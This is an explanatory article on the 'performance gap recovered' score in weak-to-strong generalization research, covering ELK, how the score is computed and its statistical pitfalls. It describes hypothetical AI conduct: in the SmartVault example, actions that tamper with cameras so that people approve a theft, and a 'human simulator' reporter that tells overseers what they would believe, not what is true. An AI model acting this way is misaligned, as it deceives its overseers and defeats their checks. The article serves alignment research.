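# Performance Gap Recovered: What the Score Shows About Whether a Model Learned the Truth or Its Supervisor

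## Weak supervisors, strong students and the two reporters

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a score for machine learning experiments in which a capable model learns a task from labels supplied by a less capable one. A PGR of 0 means the capable model did no better at the task than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the score in 2023 to study how people could train AI systems that understand a task better than people do, a problem that lies mostly in the future.

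Ordinary training assumes that whoever supplies the labels knows the answers. Chatbot developers rely on this assumption when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's responses and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more common. The method works as long as the raters can tell a good response from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether such code was safe to run, so some of their judgments would be wrong, and nobody would know which ones.

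A reviewer who labels programs as safe or unsafe might always overlook one kind of bug. A model trained on these labels might learn to tell safe programs from unsafe ones, or it might learn to predict the reviewer's labels, including the mistakes, which would fit the training data better. The developers want the model to judge safety, and they have some reason to hope it will. During pretraining, a long phase of predicting text, a large language model may already have learned to represent whether a program is safe. The labels would then only have to make clear which question the model should answer, without teaching it anything about bugs, and labels with some mistakes might still be enough for that.

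### The diamond in the vault

Two years before the OpenAI experiments, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this worry into a research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training a model to report what it knows, including things its trainers cannot check. The three wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In its announcement of the report, ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

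Their running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the machinery. Its main component is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record next. The system runs many possible action sequences through the predictor, a model of human judgement rates the predicted footage, and the system carries out a sequence whose footage looks good.

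Footage can look good even when the diamond is gone, because some action sequences swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. People who watch the predicted video see a diamond on a pedestal and approve. Yet the predictor could not have forecast what a tampered camera would show without somehow representing the tampering, so the model already contains the information these people need. Installing more cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on that, because a sufficiently sophisticated system could find plans that defeat the extra cameras too. They would rather ask the model directly.

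For that purpose they add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The obvious way to train it is on situations where people can be sure of the answer. For instance, a weak AI could run the vault, so that people could easily spot any attempt at theft or tampering. The hope is that a reporter that learns to answer correctly in these easy situations will also do so in hard ones.

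Two different reporters would pass such training. The direct translator translates the predictor's information about the world into human terms. Suppose the predictor represents what occupies every point in space, while a person thinks in coarser categories, such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator looks up where the diamond is and picks the category that covers that position. The human simulator takes from the predictor's computation only what a person would see, namely the video and the list of actions, and answers with what the person would conclude from them.

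If the predictor has its facts right, the answers to "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" come out as follows.

| What happened | The person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond never moved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber took it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A robber took it and tampered with the camera | Yes | No | Yes |

Only cases like those in the top two rows can supply reliable training labels, because the person is mistaken in the bottom row. In the reliable cases, the two reporters give the same answers, so they have the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and more data of the same kind would not change this. Which reporter training produces must therefore depend on something other than the labels, such as which is easier for the network to learn.

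Human mistakes make the problem worse. If the training set contains a wrong label, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces the label, over the direct translator, which does not. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this case aside, because the problem arises even without wrong labels. In experiments with weak supervisors, wrong labels are normal. "Supervisor imitator" is a more general name for the human simulator that also covers cases where the supervisor is a small model.

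A direct translator can be wrong, because it gives the answer that the model represents as true, and the model can be mistaken about the world. Burns and colleagues call a model honest if it reports what it believes, and truthful if what it reports is true. An accuracy test compares answers with the facts, so it directly measures truthfulness.

ELK remains open. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) restate the problem using causal diagrams and prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on how the agent behaves is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback in training is correct. In one of their examples, a model answers questions about weather reports. The reports contain temperature, rainfall and wind speed, so the developers can check answers about those. Nobody recorded whether the sun was shining,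 so no feedback can depend directly on that fact. A model that learned to give the answers its evaluators would accept could look exactly like an honest one throughout training. The theorem doesn't establish how often training produces an honest model in practice, which has to be tested by experiment.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

Nobody can yet run the experiment that matters most, with people supervising a model far beyond them. Burns and colleagues proposed an analogy: put a small model in the person's place. Small models are cheap and quick to work with, and the tasks can be ones for which the correct answers exist, so that the experimenters can check what the student learned. For each task the procedure runs like this:

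1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on examples with correct labels. (To fine-tune a model is to train it further on one task.) The result is the weak supervisor.
2. Let the weak supervisor label a fresh set of examples that it did not train on. Some of its labels will be wrong.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels and nothing else. The result is the strong student.
4. Fine-tune a second copy of the large model on correct labels. The result is the strong ceiling, and its accuracy stands in for everything that the large model could do on the task.

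All three models then take the same test, which the experimenters mark with the correct answers.

The models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The largest group of tasks was 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as commonsense reasoning, ethics and the sentiment of a text. The team converted each dataset into yes-or-no questions. For example, they split each multiple-choice item into several, each pairing the question with one candidate answer to be judged correct or incorrect. The test sets held equal numbers of both classes, so random guessing would score 50%. The supervisor's labels on these tasks were probabilities, which gave the student information about the supervisor's confidence.

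PGR puts the three test results into one number:

$$
\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{weak accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{weak accuracy}}
$$

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 70% of the test questions correctly, the student 80% and the strong ceiling 90%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 percentage points. The student closes 10 of those points, so PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. Authors also write this as 50% of the gap recovered, which is easy to misread as 50% accuracy.

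Scores usually fall between 0 and 1, but the formula allows values outside that range. A student that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative score. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that, when the images came from a different distribution, the student image classifier did worse than the weak model on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

Calculating the score also requires correct labels, both to train the ceiling model and to mark the test. Those labels would not be available for a model that no human could check. Researchers can therefore use PGR only on tasks with known answers, where they compare training methods in the hope that the better ones will also work on tasks without known answers.

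### How the score became standard

In the simplest version of the experiment, Burns and colleagues trained the student on the weak labels with no added technique, and it beat its supervisor in virtually every setting they tried. On the language tasks, it recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak and the student was trained with many orders of magnitude more compute. The largest students often recovered more than 50%.

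PGR was lower on other tasks. On chess puzzles, where the model has to name the best move, it could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. The weakest results came from reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot responses a human rater preferred. There the students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is discouraging because RLHF relies on a reward model to turn human ratings into a training signal. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

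Their best-known improvement is an auxiliary confidence loss, which trains the student towards a weighted mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer rounded to a yes or no. This reduces the penalty for disagreeing with the supervisor, so when the student already favours a different answer, training strengthens its view. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the widest gap in the study, adding this loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

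The 80% figure is a median over 22 datasets for a single pair of models, and for smaller students the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training. EleutherAI's interpretability team later repeated the experiment with a supervisor of half a billion parameters (Qwen1.5 0.5B) and a student of eight billion (Llama 3 8B). The team scored the models on how well they ranked positive examples above negative ones, rather than on accuracy, and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21, but the difference was too small and uneven to be statistically significant in the team's tests. The team notes that this is roughly what one would expect from the original curves at these model sizes.

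In the language experiments, the student may have already encountered the tasks, or similar ones, in its internet training data. Burns and colleagues checked this with images. Their supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and their student used DINO, a vision model trained on images without labels. The supervisor classified 56.6% of the test images correctly, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.42. So a student can outperform its supervisor on a task even when its pretraining included no labelled examples of that task.

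OpenAI did much to spread the method. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), its announcement of the paper, came with open-source code and a $10 million grants programme for research on aligning superhuman AI, with weak-to-strong work especially welcome. Later authors adopted both the procedure and the formula. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for instance, presents the same supervisor, student and ceiling, and the same fraction, as the established way to run such a study.

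By 2026, AI agents could work on raising the score by themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents the task of raising PGR, a problem they chose partly because a single number measures success. The weak supervisor was again a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the student had four billion, and the data were human preferences between chat responses. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 within five days.

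The score was lower on other tasks. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gives 0.94 for the agents' best method on mathematics problems and 0.47 on programming problems. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, they found no statistically significant improvement. Still, 0.97 on the original data is close to the top of the scale, and a reader might well take it to mean that the student now reports nearly everything it knows.

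PGR is calculated only from how many answers each model got right. A student that copied its supervisor exactly, mistakes included, would have the supervisor's accuracy and a PGR of 0. A student from which training had elicited everything the large model knows about the task would match the ceiling and score 1. It is natural to think of the first student as the supervisor imitator and the second as the direct translator, but real students nearly always score somewhere in between. What can a PGR of 0.5, or even 0.97, tell us about a student's reporter?

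## How one score mixes easy and hard examples

Relative to its supervisor, a student can lose accuracy only on questions the supervisor gets right and gain it only on questions the supervisor gets wrong. PGR combines these losses and gains into a net change, so two students can have the same score even if one copies nearly every label and the labels have little effect on the other.

### Corrections minus new errors

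Let *w* be the share of test questions that the weak supervisor answers correctly, which is also the supervisor's accuracy. Write *a* for the student's accuracy on those questions and *r* for its accuracy on the rest, the supervisor-error examples. The student's overall accuracy is the weighted average of the two:

$$
\text{student accuracy} = w\,a + (1-w)\,r
$$

The strong ceiling has its own pair of figures, *a\** and *r\**. PGR subtracts the supervisor's accuracy from the student's and from the ceiling's. For the student this leaves

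$$
w\,a + (1-w)\,r - w = (1-w)\,r - w(1-a)
$$

and doing the same for the ceiling gives

$$
\text{PGR} = \frac{(1-w)\,r - w(1-a)}{(1-w)\,r^{*} - w(1-a^{*})}
$$

The term (1−*w*)*r* is the share of the test on which the student corrects a supervisor error, and *w*(1−*a*) is the share on which it makes a new error by missing a question the supervisor got right. So PGR is corrected errors minus new errors, divided by the same difference for the ceiling. The score is negative when new errors outnumber corrections.

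*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) divides the data in the same way, separating the examples a teacher labels correctly from those it labels wrongly. It uses the term "pseudolabel correction" for cases where the student ends up more accurate than its labels. In one experiment, the teacher was a crude rule that called a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse was true. Among the reviews the rule could label, it was wrong on 11% of the negative ones and 33% of the positive ones. In the worst of five training runs, the student's error rates were 4% and 35%. It corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. With equal numbers of both, the overall error rate would fall from 22% to 19.5%, which could be mistaken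 for a modest improvement on both kinds of review.

### Three students with the same score

Take a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions on which the supervisor gets 700 right, so *w* = 0.70. The ceiling has *a\** = 0.95 and *r\** = 0.80. It keeps 665 of the supervisor's correct answers and corrects 240 of its 300 errors, for an accuracy of 90.5%. The gap to recover is 205 questions. Here are three students that each recover 55 of them (the values of *r* are rounded):

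| Model | *a* | *r* | Errors corrected | New errors | Total correct | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 1.00 | 0.18 | 55 | 0 | 755 | 0.27 |
| Student B | 0.95 | 0.30 | 90 | 35 | 755 | 0.27 |
| Student C | 0.75 | 0.77 | 230 | 175 | 755 | 0.27 |
| Strong ceiling | 0.95 | 0.80 | 240 | 35 | 905 | 1.00 |

Student A gives the supervisor's answer to 945 of the 1,000 questions, so it is close to a copy with a few corrections. Student C corrects nearly as many supervisor errors as the ceiling does but makes five times as many new ones. Its accuracy is about the same whether the supervisor was right or wrong, as one would expect of a model that answers from its own shaky understanding of the task. Student B falls between the two. It is as reliable as the ceiling where the supervisor is right but repeats 70% of the supervisor's errors.

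A and C have identical accuracy but call for opposite verdicts on whether the student learned the task or the supervisor's labels. C is still not necessarily a direct translator, because its 175 new errors need an explanation, which might be as simple as clumsy training. Someone who saw only the PGR would not know there was anything to explain.

The same arithmetic affects research on benchmark contamination. When test questions leak into a model's training data, the model can answer them from memory, and several methods try to undo this by changing how the model generates its answers. Researchers usually check these methods by comparing the treated model's average score with that of a clean model that never saw the questions. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two averages can match even if the treatment has not restored clean performance on any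 question. Suppose the treated model's chance of answering correctly is higher than the clean model's on half of the questions and lower by the same amount on the other half. The differences cancel, so the gap between the averages is zero.

Hou and colleagues also found a real case that comes close. They contaminated a Llama 2 model with grade-school mathematics problems and treated it with a method called LNE-blocking. The gap between the averages fell from 0.32 to 0.02, which looks like near-perfect restoration. They then measured the gap on each question separately, ignoring its sign, and averaged these gaps, giving easy and hard questions comparable weight. That figure fell only from 0.33 to 0.29.

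A similar change would separate the three students. Adding corrections and new errors, instead of subtracting one from the other, gives the number of the supervisor's answers that each student changed: 55 for A, 125 for B and 405 for C. The parallel has a limit, because corrections improve accuracy and new errors reduce it. PGR is therefore a fair measure of net accuracy, but it is misleading when read as evidence of how the student arrives at its answers.

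### Where the two reporters can differ

If the strong model represents the right answer to every question, a direct translator and a supervisor imitator can differ only on supervisor-error examples, which are 300 of the 1,000 questions in the test above.

Real models are sometimes wrong. If the model is wrong about a question that the supervisor gets right, a direct translator will disagree with the supervisor and lose the point. If both are wrong about a yes-or-no question, the two reporters give the same wrong answer. The reporters therefore differ only on questions that either the model or the supervisor, but not both, gets right.

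*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) makes it possible to estimate how many such questions a typical experiment contains. The study covers 12 pairs of supervisor and student on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues used, and it sorts the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling were right. On average the supervisors answered 79.2% correctly and the ceilings 86.3%, and the study puts the accuracy available from combining what the two know at 89.2%. If that last figure counts every question that at least one of them got right, the rest follows by subtraction:

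| | Ceiling right | Ceiling wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 76.3% | 2.9% |
| Supervisor wrong | 10.0% | 10.8% |

If we use the ceiling's answers as a stand-in for what the strong model represents as true, the two reporters would differ on about 13% of the questions. The other 87% affect the students' accuracy but don't help distinguish the reporters.

On the questions that only the ceiling got right, the students were correct 71.9% of the time, compared with 0% for a pure imitator and 100% for a pure translator. On the questions that only the supervisor got right, the students were correct 42.2% of the time, compared with 100% for the imitator and 0% for the translator. The students agreed with the ceiling more often than with the supervisor in both groups, especially where the ceiling was right, but they didn't closely match either the imitator or the translator. These figures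 are averages over 180 training runs, so individual students could also be of quite different kinds.

A higher PGR leaves less room for a student like A. The student's net gain is the number of supervisor errors it corrects minus the number of new errors it makes, so it must correct at least as many errors as its net gain. In the invented example, a PGR of 0.97 would require at least 199 or so corrections, about two-thirds of the supervisor's 300 errors. The minimum share can be much smaller, depending on the ceiling. In the averages from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is 7.1 percentage points, and the supervisor gets 20.8% of the test wrong. A student that made no new errors could therefore reach a PGR of 1 by correcting about a third of the supervisor's errors.

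### When the average rises and the hard cases do not

A supervisor often gets hard questions wrong, and a student could learn to get them wrong too. Burns and colleagues studied a simplified version of this problem by training models, without a weak supervisor, on the correct moves for only easy chess puzzles.

The puzzles came from Lichess, a chess website that treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the puzzle and the player. Both receive an Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, so puzzles that defeat strong players end up with high ratings. The team trained models on puzzles rated below a cut-off, which they varied from 800 to 1300. They used 50,000 puzzles for each model, except at the 800 cut-off, where only 25,000 were available. They then tested the models separately on all puzzles and on the hard ones, rated 2000 or above.

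Even the models trained on the easiest puzzles beat the untuned model on the test set as a whole, but on the hard puzzles they did about as well or slightly worse. Training helped on puzzles harder than the training puzzles, often up to a rating of 1500 or higher, but not beyond that. Every label was correct, so label mistakes cannot explain why the benefit stopped. The experiment has no weak supervisor, so it does not yield a PGR in the usual sense, but it does show that overall accuracy can rise a good deal while accuracy on the hardest questions stays the same.

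Other tasks have given better results. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave models easy science, mathematics and trivia questions with correct answers, then tested them only on hard questions. Their score, which is similar to PGR, divides the improvement over the untuned model from easy training data by the improvement from hard training data. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, it was usually between 70% and 100%. The score was lower when the gap in difficulty was wider. On college-level science questions, it was 74% when the prompt contained eighth-grade examples and 57% when it contained third-grade ones.

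Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They sorted the questions of six benchmarks into ten bands of difficulty, trained models on one band at a time and tested them on the others. The models did best on neighbouring bands. The benefit shrank on more distant bands, and in some cases the trained model did worse than the untuned one.

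The studies may disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues ranked questions by how often language models fail on them, and they suspect that relying on human judgements of difficulty made earlier results less clear. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues found much the same recovery with a model-based measure as with their six human ones. Either way, whether a gain in PGR reaches the hard questions varies from task to task, and the only way to find out is to score those questions separately.

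### Hard for whom?

So far "hard" has meant several things. A question can be hard for the supervisor, so the weak label is likely to be wrong, hard for the student, so even the ceiling model misses it, or hard for people, as measured by the Elo ratings. The split into *a* and *r* uses only the supervisor's mistakes.

Many of the questions that are hard for the supervisor are also hard for the student, but far from all. In the table of averages above, the ceilings also failed on about half of the questions that the supervisors got wrong. Training on weak labels is unlikely to recover many of those by any method, because the strong model could not answer them even after training on correct labels.

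The match between models and people looks looser. To estimate difficulty for models, Kordi and colleagues took the published benchmark results of thousands of language models and applied item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together. In the version they used, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

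$$
P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}
$$

The resulting difficulties had mostly weak or no correlation with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps in a solution. The number of steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another.

Some of these human measures are crude, and other evidence points to more overlap. Hase and colleagues found that accuracy fell as questions got harder, whichever measure of difficulty they used, even though the measures agreed poorly with one another. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which language models took exams written for people. The order of questions from easy to hard could be largely the same for models as for people, but how closely it matched varied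 widely between subjects and tests.

Asking a model to rate difficulty does not reliably separate easy questions from hard ones either. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates of how hard people find questions had a correlation of only 0.34 with actual human difficulty, below the older GPT-4.1's 0.44, and the models' estimates agreed more with each other than with the human data. Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 rank the questions in their language tasks and found that it tended to rate long questions as harder. Some of those may be easier for smaller models, because a longer question gives more context. The team also warns that a chess puzzle rated easy for people can be hard for a model, and vice versa.

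When the supervisor is a small model, the examples it mislabels are a sample of what is hard for small models. A human supervisor would mislabel different examples, so a student that corrects 80% of a small model's errors might correct far fewer of a human's.

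## How the ceiling and the baseline move the score

PGR is 0 at the weak supervisor's accuracy and 1 at the strong ceiling's accuracy. Measuring a student against a different supervisor or a better-trained ceiling can therefore change its score, even if its answers stay the same.

### Dividing by a small gap

Write *s* for the student's accuracy and *c* for the ceiling's, and keep *w* for the supervisor's. PGR is then (*s* − *w*)/(*c* − *w*), and small changes in the three accuracies move it at these rates:

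$$
\frac{\partial\,\text{PGR}}{\partial s}=\frac{1}{c-w},\qquad
\frac{\partial\,\text{PGR}}{\partial c}=-\frac{\text{PGR}}{c-w},\qquad
\frac{\partial\,\text{PGR}}{\partial w}=-\frac{1-\text{PGR}}{c-w}
$$

If the supervisor scores 70%, the student 82% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 0.6. Raising the student's accuracy by one percentage point adds 0.05 to the PGR. Raising the ceiling by one point lowers it by about 0.03, and raising the supervisor's accuracy by one point lowers it by about 0.02. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling were 5 points instead of 20, with the same PGR, these effects would be roughly four times as large.

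Changing the ceiling barely affects a PGR near 0, but it affects a PGR near 1 far more than changing the supervisor's accuracy does. At 0.97, the score that AI agents reached in the 2026 experiment, PGR is about thirty times as sensitive to the ceiling as to the supervisor's accuracy. Doubts about what the ceiling means therefore matter most for the highest scores.

A small gap also magnifies chance. Every accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of test questions, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for accuracy *p* on *n* questions. For 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 73%, that is 1.4 percentage points. If the errors in the three accuracies were independent, the standard error of PGR would be approximately

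$$
\text{SE(PGR)}\approx\frac{1}{c-w}\sqrt{\text{SE}(s)^2+\text{PGR}^2\,\text{SE}(c)^2+(1-\text{PGR})^2\,\text{SE}(w)^2}
$$

Two experiments with 1,000 test questions each can then have the same PGR and very different precision:

| Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73% | 75% | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 82% | 90% | 0.6 | 0.07 |

In the top row, a 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 1.3, so the student could have learned nothing useful, beaten the ceiling, or landed anywhere in between. The interval is also rough, because the 5-point gap is uncertain by about 2 points.

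Real experiments usually do better than this, because all three models take the same test. An unlucky draw of hard questions lowers all three accuracies together, and PGR doesn't change when all three move by the same amount. To take account of this, score each model 1 or 0 on question *i* and compute

$$
z_i = s_i-\text{PGR}\cdot c_i-(1-\text{PGR})\cdot w_i
$$

The standard error of PGR is then the standard deviation of *z*, divided by (*c* − *w*)√*n*. When all three models are right, or all three are wrong, *z* is zero, so only the questions on which they differ add noise. Suppose that in the top row of the table all three models are right on 650 questions and all three are wrong on 205. With one plausible split of the other 145, the standard error falls from 0.35 to 0.14. Even then, a PGR of 0.6 is hard to tell apart from 0.4 or 0.8. The calculation also needs each model's result on each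 question, so a reader who has only the three accuracies can't do it.

A student's score depends partly on chance, because it would change with a different sample of training examples as well as with different test questions. Hase and colleagues allowed for both in their study of easy training data. They repeated each experiment with five random selections of training examples and calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the results many times and seeing how much the answer varied. One of their datasets had only 603 college-level questions, so they trained most of their models on 160 examples to leave enough questions for a precise test.

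### One supervisor, two students

The image experiment by Burns and colleagues shows the effect of the ceiling. AlexNet (56.6% accuracy) supervised two students, the one described earlier and a second one. One student used a DINO ResNet-50, and the other used a stronger DINO vision transformer called ViT-B/8.

| Student's network | Student | Ceiling | Gain over AlexNet | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
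| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 points | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 points | 41.5% |

The ViT student is a better classifier than the ResNet student and improved on AlexNet by nearly twice as much, but its PGR is lower because its ceiling is 11 points higher. With that ceiling, the ResNet student's gain would give a PGR of only 22%.

Both rankings are correct. The ViT student is the better image classifier, but it fell 10.7 points short of its ceiling, compared with 3.0 for the ResNet student, so the weak labels left more of its ability untapped. The accuracy ranking is more secure. On the 10,000 test images, the difference of 3.5 points in accuracy is about five times its standard error. The difference of 0.16 in PGR is less than twice its standard error if we treat all the accuracies as independent, although that standard error is probably smaller because the students share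 test images and a supervisor.

The problem arises when researchers compare scores across students or tasks, or when a new method changes the ceiling. When the task, supervisor and ceiling are all the same, PGR is just accuracy on a different scale, so both rank training methods the same way.

### What the ceiling measures

Burns and colleagues intend the ceiling to correspond to "everything the strong model knows" about the task, but they measure the strong model's accuracy after one kind of training on one set of correct labels. This accuracy could be higher or lower than what the model knew beforehand.

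The ceiling is higher than what the model already knew if the correct labels teach it something new. A student that reported everything it knew would then score below 1, because the weak labels did not teach it the same thing. The ceiling is too low if training fails to draw out something the model already knew. A student could then score 1 while much of its knowledge stayed hidden. A ceiling that is too low is the more worrying error when testing whether a student reports what it knows, because it makes a poor result look complete.

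Some evidence suggests that large models learn little new from the correct labels. On seven language tasks, the OpenAI team compared fine-tuning with few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the model's input without changing the model. Prompts with five examples worked poorly for small models but rivalled fine-tuning on many tasks for the largest. Five examples can hardly teach a model much about ethics or science, so the largest models must already have had most of the knowledge. Hase and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from experiments with ten examples.

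The reward modelling experiments by Burns and colleagues give evidence that a standard ceiling can also be too low. Before the usual training, they trained the strong model to predict the text of the chat responses, without showing it which ones people had preferred. This improved both the student and the model trained on correct labels, so the earlier ceiling was below what the strong model could do. PGR still rose by roughly 10–20% of the gap when they used the higher ceiling, and the improvement would have looked larger against the old one. They caution that people or stronger models may have written some of the responses, so the extra step could have taught the model something new as well as bringing out what it already knew.

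The choice of training method can greatly change the ceiling. On a subset of the language tasks, the same team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations without changing the model. With correct labels, the probe averaged 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model reached 82%. If a supervisor scores 60% and its student scores 70%, the student's PGR is 0.83 with the probe as the ceiling and 0.45 with the fine-tuned model as the ceiling.

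A larger model does not always have a higher ceiling. On some of the 22 language datasets, larger models did worse than smaller ones even after training on correct labels.

Labels treated as correct can also be wrong. Hase and colleagues deliberately mislabelled hard training questions at twice the rate of easy ones, assuming that people make more mistakes on hard questions. Once the error rates reached about 10% for easy questions and 20% for hard ones, the model trained on easy questions did better on a hard test than the model trained on hard ones. Using the model trained on hard questions as the ceiling would have given a score above 100%.

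### Scores above 1 and below 0

Scores above 1 appear in published work. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, used small chat models to supervise large ones on mathematics problems. The small model answered each problem ten times, and the large model trained only on problems where one answer came up often enough. The trained model then answered the discarded problems, and its confident answers went into the training set for a fresh copy of the large model.

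With Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, this raised PGR on a set of grade-school problems from 7% to 120.5%. On MATH, a harder set, the best scores were 121% for Llama 3 and 127% for the DeepSeek family.

The rise in PGR from 7% to 120.5% corresponds to a rise in accuracy from 75.2% to 81.5%, which implies a gap of only about 5.6 points between supervisor and ceiling. The DeepSeek models had a much wider gap on the same grade-school problems. Their accuracy rose more, from 62.4% to 72.9%, but their PGR rose only a third as much, from 51% to 90%.

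The students' leads over their ceilings are also small. On the grade-school test, the Llama 3 student correctly answered about 15 more of the 1,319 questions than its ceiling did. The DeepSeek student with a PGR of 127% was ahead by about 11 questions out of 500. If we treat the accuracies as independent, the standard errors of these two PGRs are roughly 30 and 36 percentage points, so neither PGR is clearly above 100%. Shi and colleagues also report the highest score across several filtering thresholds, and the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high. The improvement over plain training is much larger and harder to explain by chance.

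A student can still genuinely beat its ceiling. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example. Suppose the right answer is 1, and the student's learning rule always halves the number it is taught. Trained on the correct answer, the model predicts 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. Trained by a supervisor that wrongly predicts 2, it predicts 1, which is exactly right because the two mistakes cancel out. Measured in squared error instead of accuracy, the student's PGR is 1.33.

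The same rule can give a student a PGR of 1 even when it does worse than its supervisor. If a perfect supervisor scores 1 and both the student and the ceiling score 0.5, the formula divides -0.5 by -0.5 and gives exactly 1. Whenever the ceiling scores below the supervisor, PGR is positive for a student that does worse than the supervisor and negative for one that does better. PGR is meaningless on such tasks, so researchers have to exclude them, as EleutherAI's team did by counting only datasets with room for improvement.

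When the ceiling model outperforms the supervisor, a negative score means that the student did worse than its supervisor. We cannot rule this out from the supervisor's accuracy alone. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, and a student trained on correct labels has an error of 2. The weakly supervised student has an error of 3 in one situation, for a PGR of 0.67, and 6 in the other, for a PGR of −0.33. The situations differ in whether the student can reproduce the larger part of its supervisor's error.

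### Averages over many tasks

Extreme scores do the most harm when they are averaged with others. Suppose the gap is 20 points on each of two tasks, and the student gains 10 and 8 points, for scores of 0.5 and 0.4. On a third task the gap is only 1 point, and slight luck decides whether the student finishes 2 points above its supervisor or 2 points below, for a score of 2 or −2. The average across the three tasks is then either 0.97 or −0.37.

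| Summary of the three tasks | Third student 2 points above | Third student 2 points below |
|---|---|---|
| Mean PGR | 0.97 | −0.37 |
| Median PGR | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Total gain divided by total gap | 0.49 | 0.39 |

A single task with almost no gap to recover can make the mean look like near-complete success or outright failure. Burns and colleagues used medians for their main language results, which protects against this, but a median shows little about the other tasks. They report that the confidence loss did nothing or made results worse on some tasks, which their headline figure of nearly 80% doesn't show. Dividing the total gain by the total gap uses every task, but gives the most weight to those with the widest gaps.

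When the OpenAI team reports means, the spread matters as much as the mean itself. In one test, they wrote the supervisor's label into the prompt to make copying trivial. The mean PGR with the confidence loss was 0.046 ± 0.108. The student recovered some of the gap on several of the tasks, though the mean alone could easily be mistaken for no effect.

### What the student could do before training

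The strong model already had some accuracy of its own before it saw a single weak label, and PGR leaves this out.

The omission matters in chess because Burns and colleagues' models had seen many chess games during pretraining and could solve some puzzles without fine-tuning, with the larger models solving more. Some students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model had solved before training. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the untuned strong model 45%, the student 30% and the ceiling 60%. The student's PGR is 0.25, which looks like modest progress, even though the model solves a third fewer puzzles than it did before training on the weak labels.

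On language tasks, Burns and colleagues put five examples with weak labels into the prompt and found that the largest models did about as well as students fine-tuned on weak labels in the ordinary way, or better. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally still did better than prompting. A good score for a very large student may therefore depend less on the training method than on how easily such a model can be made to do a familiar task. They suspect that prompting works especially well on tasks the models saw in pretraining, so it might do less well on a problem that is new to everyone.

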